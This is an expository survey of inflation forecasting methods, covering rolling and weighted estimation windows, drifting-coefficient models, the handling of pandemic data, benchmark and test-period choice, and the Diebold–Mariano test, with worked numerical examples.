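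They also considered two simpler methods. One estimates the date of the last break and uses only the data after it. The other makes a forecast from every possible starting date and averages the forecasts, so it does not need an estimate of the break date.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) designed a method for coefficients that change gradually in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*. They first test for a change and use the whole sample if the test finds none. Otherwise they estimate the current coefficients with a regression in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time, then choose the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the one these coefficients imply. The straight line can follow a trend to the end of the sample, whereas a rolling estimate reflects the coefficients near the middle of its window.

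Inoue and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with 100 observations. The variable they forecast depended on its own previous value and on a second persistent variable, and the coefficient on its own previous value fell from 0.9 to 0.5 at some date. The table gives each method's typical error in forecasting the next period, divided by the error from using all the data.

| Method | No break | Break 50 periods ago | Break 25 periods ago | Break 5 periods ago |
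|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data after the estimated break | 1.007 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 1.059 |
| Cross-validation | 1.018 | 0.701 | 0.909 | 0.937 |
| Average over starting dates | 1.019 | 0.763 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Inoue and colleagues' method | 1.008 | 0.723 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| Best window if the true coefficients were known | 0.999 | 0.668 | 0.614 | 0.639 |

All the methods did 1–2% worse than using all the data when nothing changed, and much better after an old, large break. They differed most after recent breaks. The method that estimates the break date did worse than using all the data when the break was five periods old, because the break test excludes break dates in the last 15% of the sample. Cross-validation did poorly when the break was 25 periods old, at observation 75 of 100. With Pesaran and Timmermann's settings, no window can start after observation 65, so every window includes data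 from before that break.

The best estimation method also depends on the size and kind of break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, estimating the break date worked well for large breaks, while methods that ignored the date did better for small ones. When only the size of the shocks changed, the expanding window generally did best, because the coefficients stayed the same.

### Giving old data less weight

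A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Pesaran and colleagues derived weights that vary more smoothly. If the average moves a little every period, as in Stock and Watson's trend-and-noise model, the best weights shrink by a constant percentage with each step into the past, which is called exponential smoothing.

If there was one break at an unknown date, Pesaran and colleagues suggest averaging the best weights over all possible break dates. In large samples, the resulting weights, which they call robust weights, hardly depend on the size of the break. The weight on observation t out of T is proportional to −ln(1 − t/T), except that the last observation gets the same weight as the one before it. With 100 observations, the last 20 get 52% of the total weight.

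The table gives the mean squared error of the average estimated by each of these methods in the earlier example, where the average shifted 20 quarters ago.

| Data used | No shift | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 quarters | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.170 | 0.650 |
| Only the 20 new quarters | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Last 40 quarters | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.275 |
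| Average over windows of 10 to 100 quarters | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.297 |
| Weights shrinking by 5% a quarter | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Robust weights | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.249 |
| Best weights if the date and size were known | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

For shifts between about 0.15 and 0.36, robust weights give a smaller error than either keeping or dropping all the old data. For larger shifts, dropping the old data works better if the forecaster knows when the shift happened. Pesaran and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They also forecast output growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long and short interest rates. Break dates were hard to estimate, and methods that relied on them gave poor forecasts. Robust weights and exponential smoothing did much better than equal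 weights.

With two breaks, the most recent data should not always get the most weight. Suppose inflation averaged 1.5% for 30 quarters, 3.5% for the next 30 and 2% for the last 40, with a noise variance of 1. The formula that Pesaran and colleagues derived gives each of the earliest quarters 1.4% of the weight, each of the middle ones 0.5% and each of the latest 1.1%. The earliest quarters average half a point below the latest ones, which partly offsets the middle quarters' average of 1.5 points above. The weighted average has a mean squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.025 for the average of the last 40 quarters alone. A forecaster rarely knows the three averages well enough to use such weights, but the example shows that data from a distant period of low inflation can help more than data from a nearer period of high inflation.

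### Correcting the intercept

An intercept correction leaves the fitted coefficients unchanged and adds a recent forecast error, or the average of several, to the next forecast. It is quick and does not require knowing which parameter has changed.

Suppose φ is 0.3, shocks have a variance of 1, and average inflation has risen from 2% to 4% without the forecaster noticing. The forecast for the next quarter is too low by 1.4 points on average, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1.4² = 2.96. Adding the latest forecast error to the forecast removes the bias but brings in that quarter's shock, for a mean squared error of 2. Adding the average of the last four errors instead, all from after the change, gives 1.25. If average inflation had not changed, the three mean squared errors would be 1, 2 and 1.25.

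The correction also helps after a change in persistence, as long as inflation stays on the same side of its average. In the earlier example, where inflation fell back from 6% to 2% with a φ of 0.8, a forecaster using a φ of 0.3 made errors of 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0 points. Adding the previous error to each forecast would have reduced the last three errors to between 0.2 and 0.4 points and reversed their sign.

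Intercept correction works badly at long horizons when persistence is high. The corrected intercept affects every quarter of the forecast path, so with φ = 0.9, a one-point error in the correction becomes a 7.2-point error three years ahead. Missing a two-point rise in average inflation would make the same forecast only 1.4 points too low.

### Windows and weights on actual inflation

On actual inflation data, these methods have done little to improve forecasts. Inoue and colleagues forecast US GDP deflator inflation one quarter ahead from 1984 to the third quarter of 2014. Their models included a one-lag autoregression for the change in inflation. The table gives this model's typical errors, divided by those from a 40-quarter rolling window.

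| Method | 1984–2014 | Late 2007 to mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 1.007 | 0.989 |
| Average over window lengths | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| Inoue and colleagues' method | 0.989 | 1.024 |
| Robust weights | 1.132 | 1.426 |

Averaging over window lengths did slightly better than using the full period, and it was the safest choice. Robust weights raised the typical error by 13%, and by 43% during the recession, though the latter figure is based on only seven quarters. The derivation of these weights does not allow for past values of inflation as predictors, which may partly explain the larger errors.

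Inoue and colleagues' method forecast inflation 2% worse than the fixed window two quarters ahead and 5% worse two and three years ahead. Adding unemployment to the model reversed this, making the method's error 5% lower than the fixed window's at three years. For output growth one quarter ahead, the method reduced the typical error of the simple autoregression by 5%. Inoue and colleagues attribute the difference between the two variables to coefficient stability, because tests found much more evidence of changing coefficients for output growth than for inflation.

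Later, Hall, Tavlas and Wang (2023), in *Forecasting inflation*, also found no clear gain from a range of moving-window techniques for the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom. Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2024), in *Inflation forecasting with rolling windows*, found in simulations that windows of varying length had little advantage over a fixed length when inflation was stationary throughout or non-stationary throughout, but tended to do better when inflation switched from one to the other. They also looked for early warnings of breaks, because rolling windows are poorly suited to providing them.

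Giannellis, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Policymaking in Periods of Structural Changes and Structural Breaks*, use this distinction to explain why studies disagree about rolling windows. Early studies found them useful, but mostly with non-stationary data from before 2000. Studies of the stable period from the mid-1990s to 2020 could not confirm the benefit. Giannellis and colleagues suggest that rolling windows may be sensible again after the shocks of the early 2020s. A fixed model's better performance in a comparison that ends in 2019 is therefore not evidence about the years since.

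### Letting the coefficients drift

A forecaster can let the coefficients follow random walks, as in Cogley and Sargent's model, instead of choosing which data to use to estimate constant coefficients. The forecaster updates the estimates after each new inflation figure, much as they update the trend in the trend-and-noise model.

For an AR(1) with a known average, let x be last quarter's deviation from that average, e the latest forecast error, P the variance of the uncertainty about φ, and σ² the variance of the shocks. The update is:

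new φ = old φ + e × Px/(Px² + σ²)

Suppose the current estimate of φ is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so P is 0.01. Inflation was four points above its average last quarter, so the model forecasts 1.2 points above average, but inflation turns out to be 3.2 points above. If shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of φ rises to 0.37. If they have a standard deviation of 2, the same error is weaker evidence and the estimate rises only to 0.32. If inflation had been at its average last quarter, the forecast error would not have changed the estimate of φ.

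The update depends on the variance of the shocks, so modern versions let that variance change too, as Cogley and Sargent did after criticism from Sims and Stock.

D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change*, tested such a model, a vector autoregression with two lags, on US inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. All 21 coefficients could drift, and so could the sizes of the shocks and the relations between them. The prior set the expected drift per quarter on the order of 1% of the initial uncertainty about each coefficient. They discarded simulated coefficients that would make the variables explode.

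The test imitated real-time forecasting. At each date from the end of 1969, it re-estimated the model on all the data since 1948, as published at the time, and forecast up to three years ahead with the coefficients held at their latest values. Errors were measured against the figures published two quarters after the first release, before later redefinitions of the data. The competitors were no-change forecasts, single-variable models with drifting coefficients, and fixed-coefficient autoregressions and vector autoregressions estimated on expanding and ten-year rolling windows.

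For inflation, the drifting model had a lower mean squared error than every competitor, both over 1970–2007 and from 1985 on, when simple forecasts had become hard to beat. For unemployment it was about as accurate as the vector autoregression with fixed coefficients, and for the interest rate about as accurate as the single-variable drifting model. D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013) reached the same conclusion about inflation in the published version of the study. They had expected that estimation error from the extra parameters might erase the gain. In their explanation, the drifting model detects lasting changes in inflation sooner, and unemployment and interest rates help to predict inflation once a model allows for those changes. The test period ends before inflation surged in 2021.

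In *A State-Dependent Model for Inflation Forecasting*, Stella and Stock (2012) address the problem of extra parameters. Their model splits both inflation and unemployment into a trend, noise and a shared business-cycle component. Only the sizes of the shocks drift, but this makes the coefficients of the implied vector autoregression change over time. They estimate three parameters and fix three others. They find that the estimated effect of unemployment on future inflation was strong in the 1970s, weak in the 1990s and strong again after 2008. In the revised version, they add that this estimate is very uncertain.

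Stella and Stock compared their model's forecasts one year ahead with those of the trend-and-noise model with changing variances. Their model's typical error was 10% lower in the 1990s but no lower in the 1980s or in 2000–2011. For a variant in which the business cycle also affects inflation with a delay, the error was 15% lower in the 1990s and 11% higher after 2000. Unlike D'Agostino and colleagues, they used revised data.

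Coefficients may also not follow a random walk. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, studied a general class of economic models in which people understand the economy and form expectations accordingly. They proved that, if outside influences such as productivity follow a stable process, the coefficients of the best linear model drift if and only if the economy is non-linear. The coefficients drift because the linear model approximates a curve at different points over time, so in these models drift is not evidence that policy or the structure of the economy has changed.

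The same theory implies that all the coefficients move together, because the same few shocks drive them. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues therefore let a small number of common factors determine every coefficient and variance. On US economic and financial data, this model forecast better than both the standard version, in which each coefficient drifts independently, and a model with constant coefficients. The factors moved closely with measures of economic uncertainty and of the role of finance in the economy.

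If persistence is higher whenever inflation is high, it should fall after a surge as inflation returns to normal. A random walk implies instead that persistence will stay at its higher level, and a rolling window would also keep the higher estimate for years.

### Pandemic data

In the spring of 2020 prices fell abruptly and then recovered, while from 2021 inflation stayed high for about two years. An autoregression fitted to both episodes can give very different estimates of persistence, depending on how much weight each gets.

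Suppose a forecaster has 80 ordinary quarters with a φ of 0.5 and a shock variance of 1, and measures inflation as a deviation from its old average. If inflation then falls five points below average for one quarter and returns to average in the next, the estimate of φ drops from 0.50 to about 0.40. If it instead rebounds to three points above average, the estimate drops to 0.27. Eight quarters at four points above average, added to the same 80, raise the estimate to about 0.70.

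The usual way to drop a quarter is to give it a dummy variable, as De Michelis and colleagues did for each quarter of 2020. This removes the quarter as an outcome, but its inflation rate still appears as a lag in the equations for later quarters. With two lags, the forecaster also needs dummies for the next two quarters to remove the quarter completely.

Down-weighting is suitable when the shocks were larger but inflation responded to them as usual. Pesaran and colleagues showed that if only the variance differs between periods, each observation's weight should be inversely proportional to its variance. Suppose 80 quarters have a variance of 1 and eight pandemic quarters have a variance of 9, with no autocorrelation. The estimated average has a variance of 0.0196 if all quarters have equal weight, 0.0125 if the forecaster drops the eight pandemic quarters, and 0.0124 with the best weights.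 A forecaster who drops those quarters therefore estimates the average almost as precisely as one who uses the best weights.

Dropping the same quarters does more harm to an estimate of persistence, φ. Large shocks push inflation far from its average, and the speed of its return helps estimate φ. The information in each quarter is x²/σ², where x is the previous quarter's deviation from the average and σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If shocks are three times as large for several quarters, both x² and σ² rise about ninefold, so each quarter is about as informative as an ordinary one. The first quarter after the shocks return to normal is about nine times as informative, because x is still large but σ has fallen back.

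This argument assumes that φ was the same during the pandemic. If lockdowns, supply bottlenecks and one-off government support made inflation behave in a way that will not recur, the pandemic quarters are informative about a φ that no longer applies, and dropping them is safer. If firms have since become quicker to raise prices, the recent quarters are the best evidence and the forecaster should give them full weight. The data alone can hardly settle which case holds, because a moderate change in persistence takes many quarters to detect.

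Dropping the pandemic quarters also makes forecasts look more certain than they are. In the example with 88 quarters, it lowers the average shock variance from 1.73 to 1, which would make the forecast intervals about a quarter narrower. Models with changing variances make forecasts look too uncertain after a short disruption. They usually treat a jump in volatility as permanent until calmer data arrive, so their intervals stay wide for some time.

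The choice of estimation window can determine how much the years 2020–2023 influence the estimate, without the forecaster noticing. Those years make up 40% of the data in a rolling window of 40 quarters ending in the third quarter of 2026, but only 9% in an expanding window that starts in 1984 and ends in the same quarter. The rolling estimate will also move sharply in the early 2030s as those years leave the window, even if inflation behaves no differently then.

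A practical check is to fit the model with and without the pandemic quarters and compare the forecasts. Suppose the estimate of φ is 0.7 with those quarters and 0.5 without them, and average inflation is 2% in both cases. If current inflation is 4%, the forecasts for one year ahead are 2.5% and 2.1%. If current inflation is 2%, both forecasts are 2%.

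## Choosing the test period and the benchmark

A ranking of inflation forecasts can reverse when the researcher changes the test period or the benchmark, even if the models and their estimation windows stay the same. Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether unemployment helps forecast US inflation, and much of the disagreement comes from these two choices.

### The naive forecast and the Phillips curve

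In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian tested Phillips curves built on the idea that inflation is steady at one rate of unemployment, the NAIRU, rises when unemployment is below that rate, and falls when it is above. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that US data for 1960–1983 fit this idea. Inflation held steady when unemployment was about 6% and rose by 0.6 percentage points over the following year when it was 5%. The relationship was much flatter after 1984. Unemployment of 4% would have implied a rise of one percentage point based on the earlier data and a quarter of a point based on the later data.

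Atkeson and Ohanian tried three models. The first, the textbook version, makes the change in inflation proportional to the unemployment gap. The second adds current and past values of unemployment and inflation, and the third replaces unemployment with an index of 85 indicators of economic activity. Their naive forecast was that inflation over the next four quarters would equal inflation over the past four. They compared forecasts for 1984–1999, using consumer prices, core consumer prices and the prices of personal consumption.

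No model did better than the naive forecast. Clement puts the naive forecast 88% ahead of the textbook model, at least 4% ahead of the activity index and about level with the richer unemployment model. Across 264 specifications, the models' typical errors were between 0.99 and 1.94 times those of the naive forecast. The models were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts had errors 1.01 times as large as the naive ones, though Atkeson and Ohanian could test them only up to 1996 because the Fed publishes them years later. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for a better Phillips curve for forecasting.

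### The same models in other years

The test years favoured the naive forecast. Inflation moved little between 1984 and 1999, and there was only one recession. In their survey *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson blame much of the failure on the late 1990s, when strong productivity growth, not yet measured at the time, held inflation down despite low unemployment.

Other economists soon reran the comparison. Sims confirmed the result for the period after 1984 but found that the naive forecast did poorly in 1979–1983. Fisher, Liu and Zhou found that Phillips curves beat the naive forecast in 1977–1984 and, for personal consumption prices, again in 1993–2000.

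Stock and Watson then tested 192 forecasting procedures on one set of US data from 1953 to early 2008. Their benchmark was the trend-and-noise model with changing variances. The table gives the benchmark's typical error, in percentage points, in forecasting consumer price inflation over the next four quarters. For four other forecasts, it gives the typical error divided by the benchmark's.

| Test years | Trend and noise (points) | Autoregression | Last year's inflation | Phillips curve, unemployment | Phillips curve, building permits |
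|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | 1.99 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.96 | not available |
| 1977–1984 | 2.35 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.75 |

Building permits were among the best predictors in 1977–1984 and among the worst in 2001–2007. The unemployment model was slightly more accurate in 1985–1992 than using last year's inflation as the forecast, so the years after 1992 account for most of its poor record.

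Pooling the years hides this reversal. The figures in the table imply that the unemployment model's typical error over 1977–2000 was 12% smaller than the naive forecast's, although it was 16% larger in the last eight years. Errors were so much larger in 1977–1984 that those eight years account for nearly three quarters of the naive forecast's total squared error. A comparison over a long test period therefore mostly reflects accuracy in the most volatile years.

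Stock and Watson describe the success of Phillips curves as episodic. These models forecast well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. They clearly beat the benchmark when unemployment was more than 1.5 percentage points from its long-run trend in either direction, and did worse than the benchmark when unemployment was near the trend. A forecaster could not have used this pattern at the time, because Stock and Watson computed the trend partly from later data.

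Some of the apparent reversals may be due to chance. Clark and McCracken, whose work Stock and Watson discuss, concluded that much of the Phillips curve's poor record could be compatible with a stable relationship, though they found signs that the coefficient on the output gap had changed. Stock and Watson suggest that one reason is that 1990–2003 contains only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter periods, too few to compare forecast errors precisely.

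### Surveys and central bank forecasts

*Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) compared a large set of methods and found that surveys of professional forecasters beat models, often by a wide margin. A simple path from the survey's estimate of current-quarter inflation to its long-run forecast did about as well as the full survey.

Such a path resembles an AR(1) forecast with a better starting point and a better average. If the survey puts inflation at 4% now and 2% in the long run, and the forecaster lets half the gap close each quarter, the forecasts are 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% and so on. Shifts in the average cause the most lasting errors, so it helps a great deal to take the average from people who may have noticed the shift. Ang, Bekaert and Wei found that surveys nearly always beat their best single-variable model over 1985–2002, and suggested that professionals recognise structural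 change before a regression reflects it. But in early 2021 professional forecasters failed to predict the coming surge in inflation.

Rankings of professional forecasters also depend on the period. Romer and Romer found that Federal Reserve forecasts of inflation and output were better than commercial ones for 1970–1991. D'Agostino and Whelan found that in 1992–2001 the Fed was still better only at forecasting inflation at very short horizons. Both the Fed and the commercial forecasters had also become less accurate relative to naive benchmarks. For 318 Fed forecasts from 1980 to 2019, the Dallas Fed calculated nearly equal mean squared errors of 1.63 for the Fed staff and 1.58 for the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters.

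### Three test periods from 1970 to 2024

The latest version (August 2026) of Hamilton, Ma and Xi's *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2022) extends the evidence through the inflation surge. They forecast consumer price inflation with an autoregression on six monthly lags, then added six lags of an index that summarises many economic series. One index was the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, a descendant of the 85-indicator index that Atkeson and Ohanian tested. Others were principal components, which are weighted averages that capture as much as possible of the series' shared movement.

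The table gives the mean squared error of 12-month forecasts with each index, divided by that of the autoregression alone.

| Index added | 1970–1996 | 1997–2014 | 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed index | 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| First component, standard method | 0.62 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Second component, Hamilton and colleagues' method | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.96 |

The activity indexes went from a large gain to a large loss. The second component, which mainly reflects prices and interest rates, moved the other way, but its 4% gain in the last period is small and the best of several results. The Chicago Fed index fell by an unprecedented amount in April 2020. A coefficient estimated in calmer years would have turned that fall into an extreme forecast, which probably explains part of the 1.71.

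These are ratios of mean squared errors, whereas Stock and Watson report ratios of root mean squared errors, so a reader has to take square roots before comparing the two. The square roots of the three ratios for the Chicago Fed index are 0.84, 1.10 and 1.31.

In *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026) tested 3,968 randomly generated combinations of factors on US core inflation from 1983 to early 2025. Models that use unobserved variables estimated from the data reliably beat traditional Phillips curves six to eight quarters ahead, and were more likely than those curves to beat a benchmark based only on past inflation. Testing random combinations gives researchers less room to choose a specification that flatters their model, but results from one long test period still average over several regimes.

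### Machine learning and pretrained models

Machine-learning methods can use many predictors and capture non-linear relationships. They could in principle learn that unemployment matters only when it is far from its trend, but early attempts were disappointing. According to Stock and Watson's survey, Marcellino tried 28 non-linear models, including neural networks, over 1980–2004 and found that they improved little or not at all on linear models and occasionally produced wild forecasts. Inoue and Kilian tried several methods for large datasets over 1983–2003, and almost all of them did worse than a single index of activity.

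Medeiros, Vasconcelos, Veiga and Zilberman (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*. They found that random forests with many predictors were more accurate than standard benchmarks on US data for 1990–2015. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts past dates into groups with similar conditions and forecasts the average outcome of the matching group. Its forecast can therefore never exceed the highest outcome in the data used to fit it. A forest fitted to year-on-year US inflation from 1990 to 2020 could not have forecast much more than 6%, and inflation peaked at 9.1% in 2022. The 1990–2015 test years contain no such episode. Rankings also reversed after 2020 for at least one other data-rich method, the forecasts based on detailed price data.

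Language models and pretrained time-series models add a further problem because their training data may include the test years. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact values of economic indicators from before the end of their training data, and that telling them to ignore later information did not solve the problem. A time-series model can learn about the test years even if its training data leave out inflation, since oil prices and interest rates from 2022 carry much of the same information. A test that avoids this problem has to start after the training data end. If they end in mid-2025, a researcher at the end of 2026 has about a year and a half of monthly outcomes and only one non-overlapping year-ahead forecast. Those months also come from a single regime, dominated by the aftermath of the inflation surge and the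 energy shock of 2026, so accurate forecasts in them would be weak evidence of accuracy in calmer years.

### Target and horizon

A forecast of "inflation a year ahead" can mean average inflation over the next four quarters or the quarterly rate four quarters from now. With Stock and Watson's (2007) estimates for 1984–2004, the best possible mean squared error is 0.35 for the average and 0.77 for the single quarter, which is noisier. Adding half a point to the best forecast raises either error by 0.25, an increase of 72% for the average and 32% for the single quarter.

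The ranking of forecasts can also change with the horizon, so a published result at one horizon is little guide to another. For core personal consumption prices in 1995–2007, Diron and Mojon found that a constant forecast of 2% was more accurate than a forecast equal to the previous year's inflation at eight quarters ahead, but less accurate at four.

### Data as first published

Statistical offices revise the GDP deflator and the price index for personal consumption for years after first publishing them, but they revise consumer price indices little apart from the seasonal adjustment. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis archive the figures as they stood at past dates, so a researcher can use the data that a forecaster had at the time.

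Revisions matter most for measures of slack, because a gap depends on an estimated trend, and later data change that estimate. Suppose unemployment is 5%. If a forecaster believes inflation is steady at 6% unemployment, the 1960–1983 relationship implies that inflation will rise by 0.6 points. If that rate has in fact fallen to 5%, the relationship implies no change. Researchers can see the fall in hindsight, but forecasters in the 1990s could not. Orphanides and van Norden found that Phillips curves fit well with output gaps estimated from the full data. With the gaps that forecasters could have computed at the time, the curves beat an autoregression before 1983 but not in 1984–2002.

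Hamilton and colleagues used the Chicago Fed index as published in 2024 for every past date, which gave it the advantage of revised data. This may exaggerate the index's gain in 1970–1996, and it makes the losses after 1996 harder to dismiss.

### The benchmark

A ratio of errors can be low because the model is good or because the benchmark is bad. In 2001–2007 the unemployment model in the table above was 2% better than the autoregression, 19% worse than last year's inflation and 36% worse than the trend-and-noise model. A researcher who compared it only with the autoregression would have reported a small improvement. Stock and Watson suspect that Wright's good results with averages of many models in 1987–2003 owe more to a weak benchmark, an AR(1), than to the method. They suspect the same of Inoue and Kilian's 20% improvement over an autoregression, and add that the test period included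 1983.

Stock and Watson's trend-and-noise model with changing variances is a demanding benchmark. Of 82 ratios comparing the errors of other forecasts of consumer prices, based on past inflation alone, with the model's errors, only four were below 1, and the lowest was 0.95. Using last year's inflation as the forecast is easier but gives a weaker benchmark at some dates, so it is best to report comparisons with both.

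The benchmark must also have been available to a forecaster at the time. Diron and Mojon chose 2% because it resembled the Federal Reserve's implicit aim over their test years, but the Fed announced that target only in 2012. A constant 2% is a fair benchmark for US forecasts made after the announcement, while a long-run survey forecast is a better choice for earlier ones. A benchmark with persistent errors, such as a constant used after mean inflation has shifted, also makes the usual test of equal accuracy less reliable.

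### Why searching over split dates misleads

An out-of-sample comparison needs a split date, and the data from before that date are used only to fit the models. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied what happens when researchers try several split dates and report the most favourable result. They compared a benchmark model with a larger model that adds one or more predictors, re-estimating both on an expanding window.

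Their later paper, *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, helps to explain why the date matters. Let the gain be the total squared error of the benchmark minus that of the larger model, divided by the error variance. With one extra predictor, errors of constant variance and a large sample, the gain is approximately:

gain = W(all data) − W(fitting data) + ln ρ

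Here ρ is the fraction of the sample before the split, and W is the square of the extra predictor's t-ratio (its coefficient divided by its standard error). The full-sample W does not depend on the split, so the gain is largest when the researcher splits the sample just after a period in which the predictor looked useless.

Suppose the t-ratio is 2.2 in the whole sample, 0.3 in the first 40% and 1.9 in the first 70%. A split at 40% gives a gain of 4.84 − 0.09 − 0.92 = 3.8, well above the 5% critical value of about 1.6. A split at 70% gives 4.84 − 3.61 − 0.36 = 0.9, below the critical value of about 1.4. Whether the gain is significant therefore depends on where the sample is split.

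Hansen and Timmermann simulated a search over every split date between 10% and 90% of the sample, with extra predictors that had no predictive value. The table shows how often at least one date gave a significant result.

| Intended rate of false findings | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

Even without a deliberate search, the published record has the same bias if several researchers each choose one date and only the significant results attract attention.

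Late split dates carry the greatest risk of a false finding. When the predictor had no value, a search restricted to dates between 80% and 90% of the sample still produced a false finding more than 10% of the time. Test periods that start late overlap proportionally less with one another, so their results are more nearly independent. If loss differentials are independent, the average over the last 90% of the sample has a correlation of 0.94 with the average over the last 80%, while the averages over the last 20% and the last 10% have a correlation of only 0.71.

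Starting the test period late also makes real improvements harder to detect. In Hansen and Timmermann's analysis, the signal from a useful predictor is proportional to the square root of the share of data in the test period, so it is three times as strong when the test period starts 10% of the way through the sample as when it starts 90% of the way through.

### Correcting for the search

Hansen and Timmermann's correction uses the smallest p-value:

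1. Compute the test's p-value at every admissible split date.
2. Take the smallest.
3. Compare it with the distribution of smallest p-values in simulations where the extra predictors are worthless.

With one extra predictor and split dates from 10% to 90% of the sample, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level, or below 1.1% with two extra predictors. The test combines p-values because the spread of the gain varies with the split date, so a test based on the largest gain would depend too heavily on certain dates.

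Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, treat the length of the estimation window similarly. They compute the test statistic for every window between 15% and 85% of the sample and use either the largest value or the average, each with its own critical values. The method covers rolling, expanding and fixed windows, and non-nested models. They apply it to exchange rates, where earlier studies had used windows from under eight to 26 years and usually reported only one. The method also helps a researcher who tried only one window, since an unlucky choice can hide a real difference in accuracy.

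Both corrections assume stability under the null hypothesis. Hansen and Timmermann require constant regression coefficients, and Rossi and Inoue's test for non-nested models rules out unit roots and structural breaks. Inflation often violates these conditions. An early split makes the test more powerful if the relationship is stable, but it also adds older regimes to the test period. A researcher can limit these problems by fixing the split date in advance for a reason unrelated to the results, such as the adoption of an inflation target, and by reporting accuracy separately for the years before and after known changes.

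The corrections also cover only the search over dates or windows, not the number of forecasting procedures tested. If a researcher tested 192 procedures against a benchmark at the 5% level and none was better, about ten would still appear better by chance.

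## Persistent forecast errors and the Diebold–Mariano test

Even after fixing the test period and benchmark in advance, a researcher must judge whether a difference in average accuracy could be due to chance. Researchers usually use the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Its reliability depends on how strongly the loss differential is autocorrelated. When inflation forecasts are compared with a naive benchmark, the autocorrelation can be strong enough to make the result nearly useless.

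### The steps of the test

A comparison by Coroneo and Iacone shows how the test works. They forecast year-on-year consumer price inflation in the euro area one to eight quarters ahead, for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. Their model was an AR(1) refitted each quarter to the previous ten years of data, and one benchmark was a constant 2%. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the steps are:

1. For each quarter, subtract the squared error of the AR(1) from that of the constant forecast. A positive differential favours the AR(1).
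2. Average the 44 differentials. The mean squared error was 1.418 for the constant and 0.710 for the AR(1), so the average differential is 0.708.
3. Estimate the long-run variance, which governs how far an average of correlated observations can stray from its expected value by chance.
4. Divide the long-run variance by 44 and take the square root. This is the standard error of the average. Divide the average differential by it.
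5. If the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96, reject the null hypothesis of equal expected accuracy at the 5% level.

The only difficult step is estimating the long-run variance. If the differentials were uncorrelated, it would equal their ordinary variance. The differentials have a standard deviation of 1.306, so the standard error would be 1.306/√44 = 0.197 and the ratio would be 3.6, clearly favoring the AR(1). But the autocorrelations of the differential at lags of one to four quarters are 0.83, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.23, so the 44 quarters contain much less information than 44 independent observations.

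### Long-run variance and bandwidth

Let γ(j) be the covariance between loss differentials j quarters apart, so that γ(0) is their variance. Then:

long-run variance = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + γ(3) + …]

If the autocorrelation at lag j is a^j, as in an AR(1), the autocovariances over all leads and lags sum to γ(0)(1 + a)/(1 − a). This is three times the variance when a = 0.5 and 12.3 times when a = 0.85. With a = 0.85, 44 quarters estimate the mean about as precisely as four independent observations would.

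A researcher cannot estimate every covariance from a short sample, so has to stop at some lag. Diebold and Mariano proposed using the first h − 1 covariances for forecasts h periods ahead. The error of a good four-quarter forecast consists of the shocks in the four quarters after the forecast date. Errors three quarters apart share one shock, while errors four quarters apart share none and should be uncorrelated.

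This rule is still common. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with the Phillips curve, and *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which forecasts Canadian inflation and unemployment, both stop at lag h − 1. Both also apply a small-sample correction that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997, which multiplies the ratio by:

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T]

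With T = 44 observations and h = 4, the correction factor is 0.92. The correction makes the test somewhat more cautious but does not account for correlation beyond lag h − 1. For the euro-area forecasts one quarter ahead, the rule uses no covariances, although the first autocorrelation of the differential is 0.86. The resulting ratio is above 5.

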